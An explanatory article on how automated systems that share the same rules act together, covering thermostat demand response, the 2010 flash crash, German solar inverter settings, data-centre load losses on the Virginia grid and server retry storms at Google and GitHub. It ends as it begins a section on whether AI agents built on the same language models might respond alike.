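Zhang distinguishes between heat pumps that start at the same moment and a whole region that needs more heat in the morning. The first problem is easy to fix by making each heat pump wait a random time before it starts, as in Cornell's graduate housing. But a delay of a few minutes does little to reduce a peak that lasts for hours, so Zhang recommends much better insulation for the second problem.

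### What staggering costs

For air conditioners too, a delay has to be long compared with the time they need to catch up. Suppose that in the example of 1,000 units, no room may go without cooling for more than an hour. To release the units evenly over a full 100-minute cycle, the utility then also has to switch them off evenly over 100 minutes. This lowers the recovery peak from 3 to 1.8 MW and spreads the units out again, so no further swings follow. But during the first hour of the event, the cut averages only 0.36 MW instead of 1.2 MW.

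The utility could instead keep the full cut for an hour and stagger only the release. The last units would then stay off for 160 minutes, and their rooms would warm by 2.7 °C. Because these rooms take longer to cool, the recovery peak would still reach about 2.3 MW.

Two American utilities have tested staggered starts, but to keep the cut in demand steady during an event rather than to limit the surge afterwards. Without staggering, the cut is largest in the first hour and then fades as rooms reach the higher set-point and people override their thermostats. Sacramento's utility, SMUD, wants a steady cut because the value of its programme for meeting California's capacity requirements depends on the hour with the smallest cut.

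In *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*, Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty compared SMUD customers whose events started at staggered times with customers whose events all started together. The table shows the reduction per home in kilowatts.

| SMUD events | Average, together | Average, staggered | Weakest hour, together | Weakest hour, staggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four four-hour events, 2024 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
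| Three three-hour events, 2024 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| One three-hour event, 2025 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Staggering reduced the average cut by 12 to 24 percent. It improved the weakest hour in 2024 but not in the 2025 event.

It was less clear in Missouri whether staggering reduces the total cut in demand. The utility Ameren started four groups of Nest thermostats an hour apart in two events in 2024. ADM, which evaluated the programme, found that the cut faded more gradually but concluded that staggering limits the total possible reduction. Its figures for Nest thermostats hardly show such a loss. The thermostats cut demand by about 0.87 kW on average in the staggered events and 0.88 kW in two ordinary four-hour events on similarly hot days. However, a modest loss could easily go unnoticed with only two events of each kind.

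Ameren released all the Nest thermostats at the same time, so its events could not test whether a staggered release lowers the recovery peak. The evidence that it does comes mainly from models. Shi and colleagues simulated evening power cuts in Indianapolis in 2035, assuming many more electric cars and heat pumps. If the utility restored 30 percent of the system's load within 15 minutes, the surge had a 5.7 percent chance of exceeding the available capacity. Random restart times for car chargers, short changes to thermostat settings and faster reconnection of solar panels together reduced that chance to 1.9 percent.

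Liddell and colleagues suggest replacing the single jump in temperature with a slow rise over several hours. In the example, raising the band by 1 °C at once turns every unit off for at least an hour and saves 1.2 MW during that hour. Raising it evenly over four hours saves about 0.3 MW each hour. The total saving is about the same, but the utility loses the large first-hour cut, which may be what it needs in an emergency.

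The same method works at the end of an event. If the utility lowers the band by 1 °C over four hours while the units are still spread out, demand rises to about 1.5 MW instead of 3 MW. The homes take longer to return to their usual temperature, and some owners may override their thermostats before then.

Delays are a bigger drawback for devices that help stabilize the grid's frequency, because these devices have to respond within seconds. Kasis and Lestas (2020), in *Frequency Regulation with Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, point out that random response times prevent synchronization but may make the response too slow in an emergency. They instead propose switching devices at fixed frequency thresholds, and give mathematical conditions under which the devices do not synchronize.

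## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs respond within milliseconds. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 5 percent in five minutes and regained the loss in the next ten. No news explains a fall and recovery that fast.

Staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a joint report on the crash on 30 September 2010. The CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS* lists both this report and its preliminary version. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash* (2017), examined every trade in the market where the slide began, using confidential records that identify each account.

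That market was for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall. Each contract was worth about $55,000, and all of them traded electronically on one exchange, the CME in Chicago.

### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

The market was already nervous because of bad economic news from Europe, according to CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) in *Crash Cart*. Buyers were also becoming scarce. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), an SEC adviser's speech on how the staff did their analysis, gives the number of contracts buyers were bidding for at different times that day.

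| Time in New York | Event | Contracts buyers were bidding for |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Trading begins | about 100,000 |
| 2:32 p.m. | The large sell program starts | under 50,000 |
| 2:40 | The steepest fall is about to start | 15,000 |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading | about 1,000 |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilizes | |
| 2:51 | The sell program finishes | |
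| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back at its earlier level | |

The seller was a mutual fund company that wanted to protect the shares it held against a fall in price. Its program had to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth 4.1 billion dollars. Each minute it aimed to sell 9 percent of the number traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. According to the joint report, no trader had changed its E-mini position by more in a single day that year.

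Fast traders, other intermediaries, long-term investors and arbitrageurs bought the first contracts. Arbitrageurs profit from small price differences between markets, so as they bought the E-mini they sold shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their selling carried the fall into the stock market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Shortly before the pause, the fast traders also sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought minutes earlier.

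The E-mini recovered after the pause, but hundreds of individual shares and funds were still falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny or less. The exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

### A program that followed volume

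Selling a fixed share of trading volume is a common way to handle a large order, because selling without moving the price is usually easier when others are trading a lot. A rate of 9 percent was not unusually high, since Lehalle (2013) mentions 20 percent as usual in *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process*.

The rule fails when the program's own sales create much of the volume. Lehalle describes how this could happen. Market makers, who earn money by buying from sellers and soon reselling, bought futures from the program. They did not want the risk of holding them in such a volatile market, so they sold shares to offset it. Other market makers bought those shares and offset their own risk by selling futures. Each round raised the futures volume although no lasting buyer had appeared, and one minute later the program sold more.

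The joint report compares the trading among fast traders to passing a hot potato. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, almost half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts.

A simplified version of Lehalle's calculation gives the loop gain:

$$v_{t+1} = 0.09\,(B + m\,v_t)$$

Here $v_t$ is the number of contracts the program sells in minute *t*, *B* is the volume unrelated to the program, and *m* is the number of times each of the program's contracts changes hands within the minute, including the first sale. The loop gain is 0.09*m*. If *B* is 50,000 contracts, the program's sales develop as follows.

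| Times each contract changes hands (*m*) | Loop gain | Sales per minute in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 4,900 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 8,200 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 45,000 |
| 12 | 1.08 | No limit |

The loop's gain exceeds one only when each contract changes hands at least 12 times a minute. Even if market makers could pass contracts on endlessly within a minute, the gain would exceed one only if buyers who keep what they buy took less than about 5 percent of what is sold at each step, in both futures and shares. Lehalle calls the loop explosive even when intermediaries pass contracts on only once or twice, but the gain is then below 0.3 and sales soon level off.

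The 27,000 contracts do not show whether the real gain was above one. Fast traders also traded with people who had nothing to do with the program, so nobody can calculate *m* from their total. Berman says the program sold faster than its owner expected, but a gain below one would also have caused that.

### A falling price and fewer buyers

The price was a second shared signal. To study how traders reacted to it, Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by their behaviour on the three previous days. They classed an account as an intermediary if it bought and sold all day but never held much. The 16 most active intermediaries, the fast traders, did about a third of all trading. About 190 slower ones, the market makers, did another tenth.

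The fast traders tended to buy in the same second as the price rose and sell in the same second as it fell. They also traded in the same direction as price changes from the previous few seconds, but after about ten seconds the relationship reversed. The market makers did the opposite within each second, buying as the price fell. The market makers' pattern changed during the crash, but the fast traders' pattern did not.

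A rule that is harmless on most days can amplify a fall when there are few buyers. Suppose fast programs sell 500 contracts for every point the index falls. If those sales lower the price by another fifth of a point, the loop gain is 0.2 and the fall dies out. If they lower it by two points because there are few buyers, the gain is 2 and the fall grows. As with consumers and generators in the MIT model, the outcome depends on how the two sides' responses compare, so the gain can rise above 1 without any program changing its rule.

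The fast traders could not have kept such a loop going by themselves, because they never held more than about 4,000 contracts and soon had nothing left to sell. The market makers never held more than 1,500. Other sellers had to join in. Some investors had placed *stop-loss orders*, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level, and other traders sell whenever a price is falling, so each group's sales could trigger the next group's.

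The intermediaries' limits also explain why they could not absorb the program's sales. Kirilenko and colleagues count a gap of about 30,000 contracts between long-term sellers and long-term buyers in the minutes before the crash. They cite a model by Huang and Wang in which staying in the market all the time costs money, so market makers keep too little capacity for a sudden large sale. In the model, buyers then appear only after a large fall in price, even without bad news.

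Some of the usual warning signs were missing. Buy and sell orders within about 0.1 percent of the current price remained stable for most of the afternoon, and the gap between the best buy and sell prices stayed small. The orders that disappeared were further from the current price. The public data feed covered only ten price steps on either side, or about 0.2 percent, so traders who relied on it could not see most of these orders disappear.

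### Selling together and withdrawing together

Many traders also withdrew at the same time, which caused most of the damage to individual shares. SEC teams interviewed market makers, fast traders, brokers and funds throughout the summer. Berman reports that many had reduced or stopped trading because they had hit position, risk or loss limits, or because prices were moving too fast for their systems. They could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or data errors. Trading on errors would have been unsafe, and many did not want to trade even if the prices were real.

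Each firm had its own automatic limits, but one fast fall in prices could trigger many of them within minutes. Many firms selling at once pushes prices down, and if firms stop trading at once instead, each remaining sale lowers prices more. A sell order that would normally lower a share's price by a few cents can then take it down to a *stub quote*, a placeholder bid of a penny or so that a market maker posts without expecting anyone to trade at that price.

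Procter & Gamble's share price was down 23 percent in one minute and 36 percent in the next, when almost 500,000 shares traded. Berman points out that there were not enough buyers in the whole market to put up 25 million dollars for those shares at a 23 percent discount, although the price rose by more than 25 percent in the following five minutes.

The stock market ran short of buyers after the futures market did, so the futures crash probably helped cause the stock market shortage. The SEC needed three months to combine the exchanges' records. It inferred the order of events from minute-by-minute data, so its analysis could have missed anything that happened within a minute.

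Turiel and Aste (2022), in *Heterogenous criticality in high frequency finance*, found traces of joint withdrawal in one-minute price jumps among 300 Nasdaq shares between January 2017 and September 2020. Jumps in one or a few shares mostly involved rarely traded ones. When more than five shares jumped at once, they often included heavily traded ones such as Apple and Microsoft, which seldom jump alone. Turiel and Aste suggest that firms active in many shares may withdraw from all of them when they reach a central risk limit. But a central bank announcement would also move many large shares in the same minute, and their data include neither the news nor the firms' identities.

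### The five-second pause

The CME's system automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds when it detected that stop orders were about to move the price by more than 6 index points, or about half a percent. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. The market then reopened with a single-price auction, as it does each morning.

The pause broke the chain in which each sale lowered the price and triggered the next. Buyers had time to place orders before any more stop-loss orders could execute, and the auction matched buyers and sellers as a group instead of one sale at a time. During a trading pause, orders arrive but the price cannot move, whereas during TenneT's longer delay in the Netherlands, companies keep acting while their information gets older.

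The timing is strong evidence that the pause helped stop the decline. The price fell until the pause and stabilized right after it, even though the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts within six minutes. It is hard to be sure how much the pause contributed, because there is only one such event and buyers might have returned anyway after a fall of over 5 percent.

The stock market had no equivalent. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices moved too far, but those shares kept trading on other exchanges. A market-wide halt required a 10 percent fall, and the main indices did not fall that far.

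### Disputes over the cause

#### The sell program

Several market participants told Euromoney's *Securities trading* that the mutual fund company, which the media identified as Waddell & Reed, did not cause the crash. One reason to doubt that it did is that its program sold more than half of its contracts after 2:45, while the price was rising. The data company Nanex also argued that the program only placed orders that waited for buyers, never ones that would execute immediately. But Menkveld and Yueshen, whom Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of its orders were market orders, which execute immediately at whatever price is available.

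Berman agrees that the program's individual sales do not match all the price moves, but argues that its effect took minutes to spread because it first changed how other traders behaved. The size of the order supports the regulators' view. By 2:45 the program had sold about as many contracts as the entire difference between what long-term sellers sold and long-term buyers bought, so without it that difference would probably have been much smaller. But a sale of this size would have done less harm that morning, when there were twice as many buy orders, and Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit".

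#### Fast traders

Fast traders attract the most blame, but the evidence about their role is mixed. In the stock market, 17 such firms accounted for 40 to 50 percent of trading by value, about the same share as on the days before and after. In the 15 minutes before 2:45 they became net sellers, roughly in line with other traders, and afterwards they traded much less. Berman rejects both the claim that they caused the crash and the claim that they stabilize prices.

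Kyle (2014), in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, argues that fast traders sped up the sell program by trading with one another, but that their holdings were too small to cause or prevent the crash. The argument about holdings is convincing for the E-mini as a whole, since they held about 4,000 contracts and the program sold 75,000. But the fast traders may still have contributed to the crash without changing their behaviour, because the same trading rule can become destabilizing in a thinner market. Kirilenko and colleagues caution that fast traders and prices influence each other, so the correlations they found do not separate cause from effect. They studied only completed trades and could not see which orders the fast traders had withdrawn.

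#### Late data

Price data reached some traders late that afternoon. Lehalle believes this mattered because most market participants watched only the combined public feed and did not notice that some exchanges had frozen. Some of the firms Berman's colleagues interviewed had noticed delays, but most of those that supplied buy and sell orders received prices directly from each exchange and did not consider the public feed a real problem. Their account deserves more weight than Lehalle's because they were the firms that withdrew. Doubts about the data still contributed to the crash, since firms that could not tell whether a price was genuine often stopped trading.

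#### Navinder Sarao

In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of contributing to the crash through *spoofing*, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them, to mislead others about supply and demand. According to the charges, his program kept sell orders worth 170 to 200 million dollars in the E-mini market for more than two hours on 6 May. At times they made up over a fifth of all sell orders. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home detention.

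The visible list of orders is a shared signal, so false sell orders could have discouraged buyers and prompted other programs to sell. But Sarao's program withdrew its orders at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many days without a crash. His guilty plea establishes that he was spoofing, but not how much the spoofing added to the crash. The timing suggests that it was at most one of the conditions that weakened the market beforehand.

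### Simulated crashes

An *agent-based model* simulates each trader separately, so researchers can use one to rerun 6 May without the fast traders, which they cannot do in the real market. *Rock around the Clock* (Jacob Leal, Napoletano and colleagues, 2014) describes a model in which slow traders place orders at regular intervals. Some follow the recent trend and others bet that the price will return to the asset's underlying value, and they switch between these strategies depending on which has been more profitable.

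Each fast trader becomes active only when the last price change exceeds its own threshold. It then chooses at random whether to buy or sell, sizes its order to match what is available on the other side of the market, and cancels the order soon afterwards if nobody accepts it.

Jacob Leal and colleagues ran the model 50 times, each for 1,200 simulated minutes. They counted a flash crash whenever the price fell by at least 5 percent and recovered within 30 minutes. Runs with fast traders had 8.8 crashes on average, and runs without them had none. Prices were also four times as volatile with fast traders. The crashes happened when many fast traders were trying to sell at once and the gap between buying and selling prices was large. When fast traders cancelled their orders sooner, crashes became more frequent but prices recovered faster.

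The model contains no large sell program, so a crash can happen without one. But part of the synchronization is built in, since all fast traders respond to the same price change, although they do not all have to sell because the direction is random. The simulated market also crashes far too often, almost three times a day, since 1,200 minutes is about three trading days. The model reproduces how a crash can develop, but it does not show how likely one is or how much fast traders contributed in 2010.

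Other simulations start with a large sell order. Turiel and Aste cite one in which prices fell much less when the order was smaller or when there were fewer fast traders. That fits the view that both the order and the fast traders mattered on 6 May.

### Later flash events

Similar swings have since occurred in other markets. On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within 12 minutes. On 7 October 2016, the British pound lost about 9 percent against the dollar early in the Asian trading day and soon recovered much of the loss.

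The closest parallel to the 2010 crash took place in Europe on 2 May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell shares worth 58 million dollars but entered an order for 444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of the order and passed the rest to a program designed to sell it in portions over the day. The program sold 1.4 billion dollars' worth before the trader cancelled the order, and Sweden's main share index briefly fell by about 8 percent.

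Much smaller events are common. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, searched the records of 100 heavily traded US shares for price moves of more than 0.8 percent within 1.5 seconds, made up of more than ten trades in the same direction. They found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021.

Much of this increase came from 28 January 2021, when investors who had bet against certain shares were rushing to buy them back. There were 492 events that day, 444 of them in American Airlines. Without that day, the number of events still rose by 84 percent, but the two samples do not contain exactly the same shares.

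These events look different from the crash of 2010. Most occurred just after the stock market opened at 9:30 a.m. or closed at 4 p.m., when few orders are waiting. The gap between buying and selling prices widened before the events started, and the largest price jumps came with little trading. Often, a single change in the best available price was almost large enough on its own to meet the definition.

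Henrichs and colleagues therefore think cancelled orders leave gaps in the order book, and an ordinary trade then makes the price jump across them. Both humans and machines can cause these jumps. The explanation does not involve machines reacting to one another, so a count of such jumps is a poor measure of herding. However, they did not have the full order books, so they could not check the cancellations directly.

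### Circuit breakers and price bands

The first new safeguard began as a trial within weeks. If a share in the S&P 500 rose or fell by 10 percent within five minutes, every exchange stopped trading it for five minutes. The SEC soon extended the trial to about 1,000 large companies and some funds. By October 2010, the safeguard had halted trading in about a dozen shares.

Berman compares the firms' separate pauses on 6 May to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits. A rule that makes all firms pause together solves that problem for a single stock. It does not stop an oversized sell order or keep firms from withdrawing, so Berman describes such rules as treating a symptom.

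In 2013 the exchanges began to replace these pauses with price bands, known as limit up-limit down. For most of the day, a large company's shares may not trade more than 5 percent above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. The bands prevent trades at a penny, and a price that recovers within those 15 seconds does not cause a pause.

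The trading pauses worked less well on the morning of 24 August 2015, when US shares fell sharply at the opening. The rule produced 1,278 pauses in 471 securities, most of them exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares and trade like a single one. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its shares by buying one and selling the other. They could not do this safely while trading in either was paused, so some funds fell much further than the shares they held. Although all exchanges paused a given security at the same time, pauses in related securities were not synchronized. The exchanges later changed how trading resumes after a pause.

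The market-wide halt now starts when the S&P 500 has fallen by 7 percent from the previous day's close, and lasts 15 minutes. It was triggered on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index did not reach the next threshold, 13 percent, on any of those days. These falls had an obvious cause in the news, so they do not test whether the halt can stop a feedback loop like the one in 2010.

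Traders who expect a halt may also hurry to sell before it starts, which would make the halt more likely. An industry working group looked for such a rush in March 2020 and did not find one.

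## Machines that disconnect or reconnect all at once

Machines can also act together without a financial incentive. Much of the equipment on power grids and computer networks switches itself off when a measurement passes a limit, then tries to reconnect when the fault seems to be over. Thousands of machines with the same limit disconnect together, and if they also have the same waiting time, they reconnect together, much as thermostats start together after a power cut.

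### Solar panels that switched off at 50.2 Hz

A solar inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the grid's alternating current and constantly measures the grid's frequency. Germany's solar inverters were once all set to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. Switching off some generation is the right response to a high frequency, and the shared setting was harmless while few roofs had panels.

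By 2011, Germany had more solar capacity that could disconnect at once than the European grid's reserves could replace. *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011), from FNN, the German technical body for grid rules, counted about 315,000 systems of more than 10 kW each on the low-voltage network that needed new settings. Their combined capacity was about 9 GW. The reserves of the whole European grid can make up for a sudden loss of up to 3 GW, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, from the German economics ministry (BMWi). The ministry compares the solar capacity that could disconnect to 9 to 13 large power plants.

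Suppose that on a sunny day a 3 GW surplus pushes the grid frequency up to 50.2 Hz. If 9 GW of solar power then switches off, the surplus becomes a 6 GW shortage, which is twice the original surplus and twice what the reserves can cover.

A common threshold at a low frequency is even more dangerous. NS Energy reported that other small generators disconnected at 49.5 Hz. The grid is already short of power at that frequency, so each generator that disconnects makes the shortage worse. If too many generators disconnect at 50.2 Hz, the frequency could fall all the way to 49.5 Hz.

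FNN considered several remedies. In one, each inverter reduces its power gradually as the frequency rises. In another, inverters still switch off completely, but at a frequency assigned randomly to each type. If 9 GW of solar power had thresholds spread evenly from 50.2 to 51.2 Hz, each rise of 0.1 Hz within that range would disconnect only about 0.9 GW. Total power would therefore fall gradually, almost as it would under the first remedy. Home batteries with different price thresholds also respond gradually as a group. Random thresholds spread out reconnection too, because each inverter waits until the frequency falls back to its own threshold and then another 30 seconds.

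The government ordered the retrofit in July 2012 through the *Systemstabilitätsverordnung* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2012), which required grid operators to carry it out and pay for it. The retrofit changed one number in each machine, but it took years because there were so many machines. About 90,000 systems of 30 to 100 kW were due to have new settings by May 2014, but pv magazine (2014) reported that the work was delayed because so many grid operators, owners, installers and manufacturers had to take part.

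All the older systems above 10 kW now have new settings, according to pv Europe. Since 2018, European rules have required new inverters to reduce their power gradually, and Clean Energy Wire reports that this has helped stabilize the frequency in several cases.

### Three voltage dips in a minute

On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of demand suddenly left the grid in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability in North America, found in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that most of the loss came from two automatic rules that interacted badly.

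The first rule was for reconnecting a power line after a short circuit. Equipment at both ends disconnects the line and then reconnects it, because many faults disappear by themselves. On this line, each end could try to reconnect three times. But a lightning arrester had broken, so the fault was permanent and every attempt caused another short circuit. The voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted about a twentieth of a second and lowered the voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

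The second rule governed when the data centres switched to backup power. During a voltage dip, batteries or flywheels keep the computers running, and many battery systems return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. But some data centres also count the dips, and typically, after three within a minute, they switch to their backup supply and stay on it until somebody reconnects them by hand.

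When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours. The data centres' own equipment disconnected all of it, and the utility's equipment worked as intended.

The grid could absorb a step of this size. The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes. The voltage rose to 7 percent above nominal, and operators switched off equipment that supports it. But grid planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of large power plants, not of so much demand. When demand disappears, power plants must reduce their output quickly, and plants already running at their minimum cannot do so.

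NERC recommends that grid operators consider such losses when they decide how a line reconnects. In Virginia, waiting more than a minute between rounds of attempts would have kept the count at two dips in any minute, so the counters would not have triggered. But a line would then stay out of service longer when its fault clears only after the first attempt.

Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that no individual setting was wrong. Switching to a battery costs a data centre almost nothing, while a computer failure can be very expensive. The industry adopted its cautious settings when it was too small to affect the grid, then copied the same designs from site to site. NERC describes a typical rule of three dips in a minute, which fits this explanation. But it also found many variations between manufacturers,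 so the data centres were less uniform than the German inverters.

### A larger event in 2026

The problem continued after the investigation. NERC counted two more data-centre losses above 1 GW in 2025, according to Savalia. That year NERC also issued a formal recommendation on how to connect and operate large loads, and required grid companies to report back by 28 January 2026, according to PJM (2025). In January 2026, NERC (2026) published a second review, on crypto-mining sites that reduce their demand during voltage dips. In May 2026 it issued a stronger alert that listed essential actions.

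On 16 July, FERC (2026), the US energy regulator, ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for large computing loads. Six days later, Virginia's data centres caused the largest such event yet. The following account comes from PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states.

At 7:56 a.m., a mechanical failure took a power line out of service. Data centres that had been drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. With so much less demand on the grid, the voltage rose, and the high voltage made another 1,099 MW leave. Total demand in PJM's area fell by about 3,800 MW, or just under 4 percent. (The figures are preliminary, and the two waves add up to slightly more than the total.)

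Data centres in the second wave disconnected because the first wave had raised the voltage. The second wave was 37 percent as large as the first, and PJM did not report a third. If the first wave had raised the voltage enough to trigger an equally large second one, the disconnections could have continued until few sensitive data centres were still connected.

The grid absorbed this event as well. PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, while the rules allow 30. But the step was about 2.5 times as large as the one in 2024. PJM already serves about 10 GW of large computing loads and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030.

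Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, identifies the data centres' response to voltage changes as the likely cause. PJM describes only one line fault, so dip counters may have mattered less than in 2024, in which case changing them would not be enough.

PJM (2026) asked FERC in November to approve a *ride-through* requirement, which obliges equipment to stay connected through specified disturbances. It would apply to computing sites of 50 MW or more from 16 January 2027, and existing sites would have a year to comply. NERC sent FERC its own proposal the same month, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). NERC's first standards are due by the end of 2026, but PJM expects NERC's ride-through limits only in 2027.

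To comply, some data centres would need only new settings, while others would need a redesign that takes years. Riding through a dip means letting it reach further into the building, and Savalia says some existing equipment cannot do this.

None of this prevents trouble when the load returns. The 2024 reconnection caused no significant problems, probably in part because people had to do it by hand. NERC warns that a large, uncontrolled return could disturb voltage and the balance between supply and demand. It recommends that grid operators agree in advance on how fast each site may reconnect. PJM plans to develop such limits but did not include them in its November proposal.

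### Servers that restarted together

The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025 shows how machines that all return at once can prolong a failure. A program called Service Control checks whether each request to Google's cloud is allowed. Each region runs its own copies, which read their rules from a regional database. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's incident report.

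Somebody added a rule with blank fields, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blanks, and it crashed around the world because every region ran the same code and received the same data.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. Within 40 minutes, they had turned off the faulty part of the program everywhere, and the smaller regions began to recover. But in some larger regions, including one in Iowa, so many copies of the program restarted together that their requests overloaded the database. Full recovery in Iowa took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

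The shared signal was the chance to restart, and each copy's rule was to contact the database immediately. Google's report does not include the number of copies that restarted or the number of requests the database could handle. The load was clearly too much for the database, because engineers had to limit how many copies could start at a time and send some traffic to other databases.

According to Google, Service Control lacked *randomized exponential backoff*. With this method, a program that gets no answer waits a random time before trying again, and the range of possible waits grows after every failure.

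### How retries keep a service down

Suppose that 60,000 servers need to read a database that can answer 10,000 requests a second. A server that gets no answer within one second gives up and sends its request again. If requests arrive faster than the database can answer them, they form a queue, and the database works through old requests from servers that have already stopped waiting. For simplicity, assume that no server gets a useful answer in any second with more than 10,000 requests.

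An engineer now repairs the fault that first interrupted the service, but the service stays down for as long as the servers keep retrying. The database could answer all the servers in six seconds, but their 60,000 requests all arrive in the first second and fail. The servers send the same 60,000 requests again in the next second.

Longer waits do not help if they are the same for every server, because all 60,000 requests still arrive together. Suppose instead that each server makes one attempt at a random moment in each of four successive windows, lasting one, two, four and eight seconds.

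| Attempt | Length of period (seconds) | Peak requests per second, same waits | Requests per second, random moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 60,000 | 15,000 |
| 4 | 8 | 60,000 | 7,500 |

When servers retry at random moments, the fourth round stays below 10,000 requests a second, and all the servers get an answer within 15 seconds. The retry periods have to grow because a server has no information about how many others are trying. If the periods stayed at two seconds, 30,000 requests would arrive every second and the service would never recover. Starting with one-minute periods would make servers wait unnecessarily after a small fault.

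This works well for a fixed group of servers, but less well for a service that constantly receives new requests. For example, a login service might be able to answer 10,000 requests a second and receive 8,000 new ones. If every app retries once a second, the load reaches 480,000 requests a second after a minute without answers. If the apps instead wait 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 seconds between attempts, the service receives 8,000 new requests and 40,000 retries every second. That is a tenth of the load, but still almost five times what the service can answer. Random waits cannot solve this because the requests are already spread out.

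Such a service also needs a limit on retries, such as a *retry budget*, which caps them at a share of normal traffic. If the apps together may add only one retry for every ten new requests, the load stays at 8,800 requests a second and the service can recover.

### GitHub's outage in August 2026

On 17 August 2026, a retry problem of this kind slowed the recovery from an outage at GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. The outage began when a new peak in traffic overloaded network equipment in one data centre. Slow replies then triggered an undiscovered bug in the code editor VS Code, which made the editor send many extra login requests. According to GitHub's write-up, traffic to the login service for Copilot, its AI assistant, rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000. *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes and discusses the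 write-up.

Pingoru's *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026) shows that GitHub reported at 16:36 UTC that it had dealt with the faulty component. But some applications still had trouble logging in to Copilot, and GitHub did not declare the outage over until 21:15. Hochstein notes that GitHub could not distribute a corrected editor during an outage. Instead, its engineers blocked the login requests before they reached the overloaded service, then gradually let them through again.

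It is hard to choose how quickly to let work in. During an outage on 26 August, GitHub's engineers limited incoming work to relieve a database, but they first set the limit slightly too high to protect it fully. GitHub (2026) plans to add an automatic limit that takes effect when the database shows signs of stress. After an earlier outage on 17 August, the company also began to introduce retry limits, retry budgets and variable timeouts between its own services, according to *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (GitHub, 2026).

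### Two controllers with the same logic

Identical rules can also make machines fail to act when they should. On 20 October 2026, a cable fault cut power to a Google data centre serving the company's London region. The emergency generators did not start, for reasons explained in Google Cloud's incident report (2026).

The site normally had two power lines, but engineers had disconnected the second one for repairs. Two controllers could start the generators, so that one could take over if the other broke, but both used identical logic and the same sensors. These sensors measured the second line's voltage on the grid side of the open switch, where the line still had voltage although it was not supplying the building. The shared logic did not account for this, so both controllers treated the power supply as healthy and did not start the generators. The batteries ran out within seven minutes.

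The failure then spread to computers that still had power. Google's cloud region in London has three zones, and when one fails, software moves much of its work to the others. If three zones are equally busy, losing one adds 50 percent to the load on each of the remaining two. In London, the sudden demand used up the spare capacity in the other zones and caused delays and errors there. The disruption lasted just over six hours.

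Google corrected the controllers' logic within a week. It also planned to check its sites worldwide that have similar power systems and controllers from the same manufacturers, because they could contain the same mistake.

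## Whether AI agents built on the same models react alike

Google's two controllers failed together because they ran the same logic. It is harder to tell whether AI agents share a response rule. These agents are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that have been given instructions and permission to act, for example to trade shares or schedule charging. The models learn their behaviour from text, so nobody writes down their response rule. But many companies build agents on the same few models, so thousands of agents with different owners might react to a price or a news report in the same way.

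### Why a larger number of agents may not help

Suppose that *n* agents each buy an amount of electricity that varies from hour to hour with variance σ². The correlation *r* between two agents is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If every pair has the same correlation, the variance of the agents' average purchase is

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

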